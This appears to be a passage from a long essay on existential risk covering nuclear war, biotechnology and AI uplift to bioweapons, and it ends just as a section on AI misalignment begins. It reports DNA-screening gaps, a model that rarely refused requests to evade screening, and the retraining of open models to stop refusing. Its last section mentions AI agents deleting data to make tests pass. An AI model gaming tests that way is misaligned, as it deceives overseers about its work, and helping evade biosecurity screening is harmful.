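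Nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without submarines, so the case for this rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. The stability-instability paradox is a well-known objection. If both sides are sure that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller wars, which can escalate. In May 2025 Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda report that both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, but that the clash left a serious risk of sudden escalation. Nuclear weapons did not prevent that conflict, though they may well have helped to limit it.

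Some weapons make it harder to keep a war conventional. Five countries have missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a government under attack may not know which kind is coming. If it destroys such missiles on the ground, it may hit part of the enemy's nuclear force without meaning to.

The search for a secure second strike also keeps the arms race going. Kristensen and Korda suggest it may be the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing their arsenals. China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is developing an early-warning system, apparently to make sure it could retaliate. American planners see a larger force aimed at them and consider adding weapons.

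### How retaliation could become less certain

Better sensors could restore the incentive to strike first. If satellites could track every mobile missile launcher, or underwater sensors could track every submarine, an attacker might hope to destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once. Even if no attacker had this ability, a state that feared one did might put more weapons on alert or give commanders at sea more freedom to fire.

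Missile defence can have a similar effect, even when it works badly. A defence that can stop 50 warheads is almost useless against 1,000, but if a surprise attack has left the enemy with only 60, it reduces the retaliation to ten. For this reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, mainly because it wanted protection from smaller nuclear powers, but a defence built for that purpose may still alarm a larger power.

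AI might help with the tracking or be used in the chain of command. A program that wrongly identified an attack could mislead officers who had only minutes to check it, and leaders who expected an enemy to act very quickly might hand decisions over to AI. AI could also reduce risk by catching faults that people miss. Secrecy makes AI's current role hard to judge. Kristensen and Korda report the working assumption that it mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and has little part in targeting, launch authority or advice during a crisis. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance.

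Policy also affects states' incentives. For decades American planners have wanted forces that could destroy enemy nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them in flight, which they call damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) calls this aim a key driver of past arms races and reports that the Pentagon is considering giving it less weight. The same plans would emphasize smaller nuclear weapons for regional wars more. Russia and China might then have less reason to fear a disarming strike, but more reason to expect a regional war to turn nuclear. Whether this would be safer overall depends largely on whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited, which has never been tested.

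### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and the United States, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. President Putin had offered to respect the main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied and instead called for a new treaty that would cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. Russia announced that it would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first.

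Neither the United States nor Russia had announced a rapid build-up by early December. But each could put stored warheads onto existing missiles, and Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could do so faster. The two governments stopped exchanging data on their forces in 2023, so each has to guess more about what the other is doing.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. They repeated the old formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and mentioned no negotiations on reducing arsenals. The Arms Control Association is sceptical in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026),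 because the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. One small sign of movement was that President Xi, in a statement before the meeting, did not repeat China's usual demand that the others make deep cuts first, according to the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The last official counts, from 2022, were 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it fills every launcher. No country would have to dismantle anything, and satellites could do the counting without inspectors on the ground, so the sensors that threaten second-strike forces would also help to limit them.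 The cap would not cover warheads, and Lewis accepts that it would not stop China from catching up. He thinks it would give the three countries time to talk before the arms race speeds up.

### False alarms and close calls

A nuclear war could also start by mistake, despite states' incentives to avoid one. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A leader who wants to launch before incoming missiles land has only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

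On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo prepared and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm him. In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with guns firing and dazzling lights, and the captain thought he was under attack. Both accounts describe a moment of confusion, but they differ on how close anyone came to firing.

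On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training scenario that had somehow got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings.

The best-known case is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed the common claim that Petrov saved the world, stating that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence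 of a single system. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but US-Soviet relations were very bad that autumn, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

An optimist can say that the checks worked in every one of these episodes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied American nuclear accidents in the early 1990s, was more worried. He found that complicated safety systems can fail in ways their designers never imagined, and that organizations are often slow to learn from such failures.

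Suppose there have been 20 close calls with nuclear war. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of escaping all of them was about 12 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it was about 82 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it was 98 per cent. The fact that none led to nuclear war therefore makes it hard to believe that the typical close call was as dangerous as the most alarming accounts suggest, but it is weak evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

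### Estimating the yearly risk

Most published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war fall between a few hundredths of 1 per cent and several per cent. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of emergency food sources, cites two quantitative models that estimate the probability of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year.

Models of this kind usually break the path to war into steps. The engineer Martin Hellman did so in 2008 for a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that might have begun such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year, and supposed that one in three would become a full crisis. He then gave the crisis a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and gave that use a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures gives

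0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or 0.02 per cent a year. The high figures give 0.5 per cent. Only the first number comes from counting events. The last two are judgements, and they account for the whole of the 25-fold gap between his answers. He also left out other routes to war, so the total risk would be higher.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled one of those other routes, in which Russia or the United States mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They combined the historical rate of serious false alarms with estimates of how often leaders would believe one and launch. Their central estimate of the risk was about 1 per cent a year, but the top of the plausible range was more than a hundred times the bottom. Here too, the data are best for the alarms and poorest for the decision to launch, which matters most.

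Another approach ignores the causes and uses only the record of 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear attack. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little history, gives an annual probability of 1/(81 + 2), or about 1.2 per cent. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, and a common alternative gives about half as much.

If the yearly risk of a nuclear attack had been a constant 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 0.999^81, or about 92 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been about 44 per cent, and at 3 per cent about 8 per cent. The absence of an attack is therefore fairly strong evidence against a rate of 3 per cent or more, but only weak evidence for 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent, which it favours by about two to one. Someone who began by thinking all three rates equally likely would end up with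 probabilities of about 64, 31 and 6 per cent, and their average estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 1.4 to 0.5 per cent.

The calculation wrongly assumes that every year was equally dangerous. If 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the lower end of Kennedy's guess, and every other year carried 0.1 per cent, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear attack would still have been about 62 per cent. We therefore can't rule out from the record that the world was very lucky in one year. A separate problem is that only survivors can examine the record. An average over the Cold War, the quiet 1990s and the present is also not a good guide to the coming decades, when China will have a much larger arsenal and there may be no binding limits on any state.

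### Whether a nuclear war would be existential

In a nuclear war, blast, fire and radiation would kill enormous numbers of people, mostly in and around the countries under attack. The greater threat to everyone else is nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce soot. If enough of it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out, it would block sunlight for years. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and harvests would fail far from the fighting.

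Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated the climate effects of nuclear wars of different sizes, then used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people the remaining food could support. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. The largest war in their study used 4,400 weapons and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The nine nuclear states now have slightly fewer warheads than this on missiles and at bomber bases, but Russia and the United States have more in their usable stockpiles. Such a war is therefore still possible despite the cuts since 1986, but it would use more than half of the two countries' combined stockpiles, including some warheads now in storage, and most of the weapons would have to start large fires.

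Critics doubt that the soot would rise so high. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found much less soot in the stratosphere and a much milder effect on the climate. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to represent a dense city. The dispute is about how city fires behave, so a result for small bombs in South Asia doesn't settle what hundreds of larger explosions would do elsewhere.

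The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds major gaps in the evidence at every stage, from the explosions to the effects on society. It identifies the fires and their smoke, and the ways people would respond, as the most uncertain parts, and warns that uncertainty builds up from one stage to the next. For example, if the amount of fuel, the share that burns and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or twice the best guess, the amount of soot in the stratosphere could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to eight times as much. The review recommends that research groups run their models on the same cases and compare the results. It does not cover radioactive fallout, so it isn't a full account of the harm.

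Even the worst of these estimates falls short of extinction. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly. The death tolls also depend on what people do afterwards, such as whether countries keep trading and how quickly farmers change crops. The southern hemisphere would probably cool less than the north. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models how New Zealand could feed itself on frost-resistant crops if all its foreign trade stopped, in scenarios ranging from no nuclear winter to a severe one. A few such places would be enough for the species to survive, though not necessarily to rebuild an industrial civilization.

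A nuclear war could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never recovered, or if the collapse left them exposed to some further disaster. There is very little evidence on how likely this is. Suppose that the risk of full-scale war is 0.5 per cent a year, and that one such war in a hundred would lead to extinction or permanent ruin. Nuclear weapons would then carry an existential risk of one in 20,000 a year, or about 0.5 per cent a century. If it were one war in ten, the risk would be close to 5 per cent a century. This is a state risk, which continues for as long as the weapons exist, and Kristensen and colleagues see every indication that all nine nuclear-armed countries mean to keep their arsenals indefinitely.

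## Biotechnology and the number of people able to cause mass death

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, because building them takes rare material and a large industry. Pathogens, by contrast, copy themselves, so a small team that released a sufficiently contagious one could in principle kill as many people as a nuclear war. The necessary skills are spreading because they are also needed in medicine. The worry about biotechnology is more about how many people could make a weapon than about how destructive the largest one could be.

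US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to their 2026 assessment, cited in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. But a contagious weapon is poorly suited to war, since it may spread back to the country that used it. Most arguments that biological risk will rise with technology concern individuals and small groups.

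### Attackers, motives and odds

A rough estimate of how often such attacks would succeed multiplies three numbers:

successful attacks per year ≈ N × w × s,

where N is the number of people able to mount an attack, w is the share of them willing to try in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30,000 people are able, one in a million of them tries each year, and one attempt in ten works. That gives 0.003 successes a year, or about one every 330 years. If 10 million people were able and nothing else changed, there would be one a year. Nobody in this example has become more violent, and no pathogen has become deadlier.

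Nobody knows what share of people would be willing to cause mass death. Bostrom's guess that the apocalyptic residual exceeds one person in a million counts everyone with the motive, including those who don't act in a given year. Someone with murderous wishes may never carry out a project that takes months. If only one in thirty of these people tried in any given year, a population of 10 million people with the ability would produce a successful attack about every 30 years.

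Nobody has deliberately started a pandemic in the 50 years or so since scientists learned to splice genes, but we can't infer much from that record. If the true rate had been 0.003 a year, the chance of seeing no such pandemic would have been 86 per cent, so the illustration is consistent with the record. So are many others, including some in which nobody is willing to start one. Few people had the ability during that period, so the record also can't show what would happen if millions had it.

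A successful attack here means one that causes mass death, which is far short of extinction. If one in a thousand such attacks led to extinction, the existential risk would be 3 in a million a year with 30,000 people able to carry out an attack, and 1 in 1,000 a year with 10 million. The second figure is not a long-run forecast, because a world that suffered such an attack every year would restrict biology severely, improve its defences, or collapse.

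### Joy's warning and Amodei's addition

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had required rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not require large facilities or rare materials, and so would put new kinds of accident and abuse within reach of small groups. He called this "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and wanted humanity to give up some lines of research.

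Amodei quotes that passage at length. He thinks Joy was too pessimistic and doesn't want to abandon whole fields, but he suggests that the ability and the motive to cause mass death may be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined character, and therefore a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the patience and training. An AI model would break the correlation if it could guide such a person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help a customer fix a computer.

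In the formula, this means w differs between groups. Suppose only one expert in ten million would attempt an attack in a given year, compared with one in a million among everyone else. Then 30,000 experts produce 0.0003 successful attacks a year, and 10 million newly able amateurs, with the same one-in-ten chance of success, produce one. The rate has risen more than 3,000-fold, although the number of able people has risen only about 330-fold. If Amodei is right, today's low rate of attacks is a poor guide to the future because it reflects the motives of an unusually stable group.

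His evidence for the correlation is thin, mostly a sketch of what experts are like. He acknowledges that many known terrorists have been fairly well educated, but answers that we would see this if attacks were hard, since only able people would succeed and become known, however rare they were among those with the motive. That is a fair reply, but it also means we can't use a list of successful attackers to test his claim. His better evidence is that less capable people do commit crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings.

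Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people who could cause mass death with a pathogen may not do it. The pathogen might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed individuals might also give up on a project that takes months. But he thinks it would be reckless to rely on this, because some ideological terrorists are very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and one successful attack could kill millions. Even so, he thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible.

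Killers also copy one another, as he notes in a footnote, which complicates the simple formula. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, while mass shootings became more common later, and he sees no technological change behind the shift. The willing share may therefore stay near zero for years and then jump after a single well-publicized attack.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

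The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came close to testing whether a well-funded group could cause mass death with biological weapons. It had thousands of members, ample money, its own laboratories and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who preached about the end of the world. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, worked on its biological weapons. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the top of a Tokyo building, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Amodei notes that Endo also tried to produce Ebola and failed. The cult's chemical weapons were more effective, and in 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more.

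In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biodefence scientist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the spores' origin, so his guilt is probable but unproven. The sender told recipients to take penicillin. Investigators thought Ivins may have wanted to revive interest in an anthrax vaccine he had worked on, a different aim from killing as many people as possible. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person.

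These cases fit Joy's argument badly. He feared individuals who needed no large facilities, but Ivins (if he was guilty) worked in one of the best-equipped government laboratories in the world, and Aum had built its own. In the 26 years since Joy's essay, no amateur has caused mass death with biology. Aum was rich and determined and had a trained scientist, yet it couldn't make a biological weapon work, which suggests that s may be much lower than one in ten.

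The cases of Endo and Ivins support Amodei more, but only in part. The attacks took skills that few people had, as he would expect. But the cases also show that training doesn't reliably rule out bad intentions. Two cases are too few to measure a correlation between training and intent, and nobody knows how many other experts were tempted but did nothing.

Few people would want to start a pandemic even if they could. Most political violence is meant to hurt a particular enemy, win a concession or attract supporters, and a pandemic would also kill people on the attackers' own side. That leaves apocalyptic cults, a few people who hate humanity in general, and some who misjudge what they are releasing. Amodei worries that advances in biology might eventually let attackers select their victims by ancestry, which would weaken this deterrent by reducing the danger to their own side.

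### Cheap DNA and leaky screening

Joy was right about materials, at least for DNA. The price of a synthetic gene fell from roughly $10 per letter around 2000 to less than ten cents by the late 2010s. A sequence of 10,000 letters, about the length of many small viral genomes, would have cost roughly $100,000 at the earlier price and less than $1,000 at the later one.

A team at Stony Brook University announced in 2002 that it had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2018 a Canadian team reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a far longer genome than poliovirus, from DNA bought by mail order for about $100,000. Both teams had years of experience with such viruses. For most people money was never the main obstacle, so a hundredfold fall in the price of DNA doesn't multiply the number of people able to make a virus by a hundred.

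Companies that sell DNA can still refuse an order. Many compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no federal rule in the United States required them to do so. He cites an MIT study by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus's sequence. In September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder's *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.

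The MIT result is alarming but limited. The researchers tested whether companies would ship DNA, not whether the buyer could turn it into a virus, and people who knew a lot about screening designed the disguise. Many people also have some immunity to descendants of the 1918 strain, so its return would probably not repeat the original pandemic. Esvelt has a stake in the subject because he has helped to develop screening software. Still, 36 of the 38 companies shipped the DNA, so screening at the time would have been a weak obstacle for a knowledgeable attacker. The main protection was the difficulty of turning the DNA into a virus.

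### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

AI models now do very well on written tests of that work. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports that its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated virology test that includes images. The experts averaged 0.22. But Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that models quickly reach top scores on such tests, and that even tests of practical skill leave out many complications of a real laboratory.

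The argument depends on uplift, which is how much a tool such as an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made the largest laboratory measurement of uplift in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with no safety filters running. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

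The participants had five tasks that together imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the main result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent, and with so few successes the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

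The detailed results favour AI a little more. In cell culture, 69 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

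In the same model, the estimated improvement for the whole three-task sequence is only a factor of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If a factor of 1.42 applied separately to each of three stages, overall success would be nearly three times as likely. But gains on separate tasks need not compound, partly because the same capable people tend to succeed at all of them.

The result surprised many people. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who are professional forecasters with strong records. The respondents expected AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 per cent. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

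There are two possible explanations for the small effect. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. The other is that the advice from the 2025 models was bad.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a good deal of bad advice when they reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and method, which requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because their orders included the right pieces, but many had also ordered several others and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started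 the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41 per cent, whereas the original count would have implied a success rate of 21 per cent.

The people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands, so 41 per cent is probably too high for the rest. Still, the reanalysis makes the original result much less reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift, a reasonable prediction that has not yet been tested.

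AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the laboratory trial, tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. It had only 57 participants, ten of whom had no scientific background. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this figure with the weak result in the laboratory. A fourfold gain in accuracy on test questions doesn't mean four times the chance of making a weapon, because a project can fail at any of its physical steps.

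Researchers disagree about how long those physical steps will hold people back. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people confuse two kinds of skill. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years, but learning routine techniques takes days or weeks, and in their view the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills. Americans earned about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and around 7,500 students, including schoolchildren, enter an annual competition to engineer living systems.

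The trial supports this for cell culture, where more than half of the beginners succeeded without AI. It gives less support to the argument as a whole, since only nine participants, about 6 per cent, finished the three core tasks in eight weeks, working in a laboratory that others had built and stocked. Still, if 6 per cent of a few million science graduates could do the same, N would already be large, and the obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials unnoticed and getting a dangerous agent to spread, would matter more than laboratory skill.

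### What the AI companies have found

The companies' own results show the same gap between planning and doing. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this as the only such trial among seven developers. Amodei says the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that a company study in a real laboratory found no evidence of uplift, and that all the participants did surprisingly well, with or without AI.

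A company that sells AI models has a reason to play down their dangers, and perhaps also to make them sound powerful. Anthropic published a null result alongside more worrying ones, which is some reason to take both seriously. But the studies are small and measure different things. A better plan can greatly help someone able to carry it out, but is otherwise of little use.

For that reason, uplift to trained people may matter more than uplift to beginners, as *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues. An expert already has the manual skills and can tell good advice from bad. In the formula, helping experts raises s for a small group, while helping novices adds to N. Hong and colleagues tested only the effect on novices.

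Evidence on how much AI helps experts is growing but mixed. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests in April 2026, reports that participants in a virology planning trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with the newest model and 6.6 with its predecessor, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. When Anthropic later assessed Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. It also made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures, and users who knew how to challenge it were more likely to notice these mistakes. This suggests that present models help skilled people most, which would strengthen the link between people's ability and the danger they pose.

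A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company can't say confidently whether its recent models do, so it adds safeguards as though they do. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic says that none of its models has crossed it, but that this was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

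Outsiders have questioned how well the evidence supports such judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the decision on Mythos 5.1, objects that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for the higher threshold since at least late May 2026. It also estimates that the human participants in one test, on designing RNA sequences, had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate the model's ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the next version, released in November, also falls short of the higher threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. He quotes Anthropic's report that no team in a planning exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although most participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

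OpenAI's models look similar. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, describes the company's newest model as highly capable in biology, with no distinct jump over earlier ones. SecureBio also found that one early version rarely refused requests to evade DNA screening when its separate filters were off, which OpenAI corrected before release. Refusals and filters reduce the number of people who can get dangerous help from the companies that use them, but anyone can download an open model and train it to stop refusing.

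Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. According to Gounder, all five involved scientists rather than beginners. Their work could have supported weapons, but such research can also have legitimate aims, so the scientists may not have been planning attacks. The Florida broadcaster WDBO quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

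AI may also change what the best-equipped people can do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can run specialized biological design software that once required training, and how experts can use these agents to try far more designs. That would raise the possible damage per attack as well as the number of attackers. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) knew of no credible claim that an AI model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. Models have become much better at biology since then, but according to Anthropic they still rarely produce new ideas in this area.

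### Accidents

A laboratory can start an epidemic by accident, even if everyone who works there is trying to save lives. The risk depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens, the chance that a pathogen escapes from any one of them in a given year, and the chance that an escape starts an epidemic. More laboratories mean more risk unless each becomes safer.

Dangerous pathogens have escaped many times. In 1977 an influenza virus nearly identical to strains from about 1950 spread around the world. Since influenza normally changes every year, researchers think the virus had been in a freezer and got out through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. By one estimate it killed 700,000 people. At least 66 people died in 1979 after anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. The virus that causes SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in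 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escapes infected nine people, one of whom died. Whether COVID-19 began with infected animals or a laboratory accident is still in dispute.

None of these came close to ending civilization, but the 1977 pandemic probably killed more people than all bioterrorists have. So far, carelessness has been a greater danger than deliberate attacks. That might change if millions of people could build pathogens, though accidents would increase along with attacks, and amateurs would have worse safety equipment.

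The risk that laboratory research will accidentally start a pandemic is very uncertain. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work in one laboratory on highly transmissible, virulent influenza carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Twenty such laboratories would create a risk of 0.2 to 2 per cent a year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research, calculated from the safety measures at his own laboratory that the virus would escape and spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that he had hardly allowed for human error. Given the history of escapes, their case is much stronger, although their own figures rest on accident rates from laboratories that were mostly studying other pathogens.

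This is a state risk, but unlike terrorism it comes from fairly few institutions, which governments can inspect. A ban on the most dangerous experiments would have a drawback if those experiments helped scientists prepare vaccines.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the danger of somebody eventually building a complete bacterium from mirror-image molecules. The large molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins in every known organism are built from left-handed units, and DNA from right-handed ones. Nobody has built a mirror-image bacterium yet, but chemists can already make some of its molecules, which may be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

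Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed in the body. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it would spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants worldwide. Few other biological scenarios lead so directly to extinction, because the bacterium would not need to pass from person to person and could also destroy food supplies. According to a technical report that accompanied the warning, mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades.

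Several of the warning's authors had been interested in making mirror cells themselves, and one, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, abandoned her work in that direction. The warning is more credible because it went against their own research interests, but it could still be wrong about the biology, which nobody can test without taking some of the risk.

Critics have mostly questioned how near the danger is and how much research should stop. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror bacterium remains far beyond present abilities and that broad restrictions would hold back useful chemistry. Another doubt is whether a mirror organism could find enough food, since most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients have no handedness, however, a point already made in the original warning. Scientists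 do not yet know how fast such a bacterium could grow outside a laboratory or how well immune systems would cope with it. Those who met in 2025 broadly agreed that nobody should build a mirror cell, but disagreed about how close to one research should come.

Nobody can make mirror life yet, so N is currently zero. The scientists in the few laboratories that might eventually learn how know one another, so restraint by a small number of people could prevent the danger. Amodei thinks a much more capable AI model might discover the method far sooner and help somebody use it. Prevention would then also depend on the restraint of people other than the scientists who have agreed to hold back.

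## Whether more capable AI systems are more dangerous

An AI system can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents that run programs, search files and send messages for hours with little supervision. Sometimes an agent does something its developers did not intend, such as deleting data to make a test pass. This is called misalignment, and whether it becomes more dangerous as models improve depends on more than their capability.

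### Capability, propensity and access

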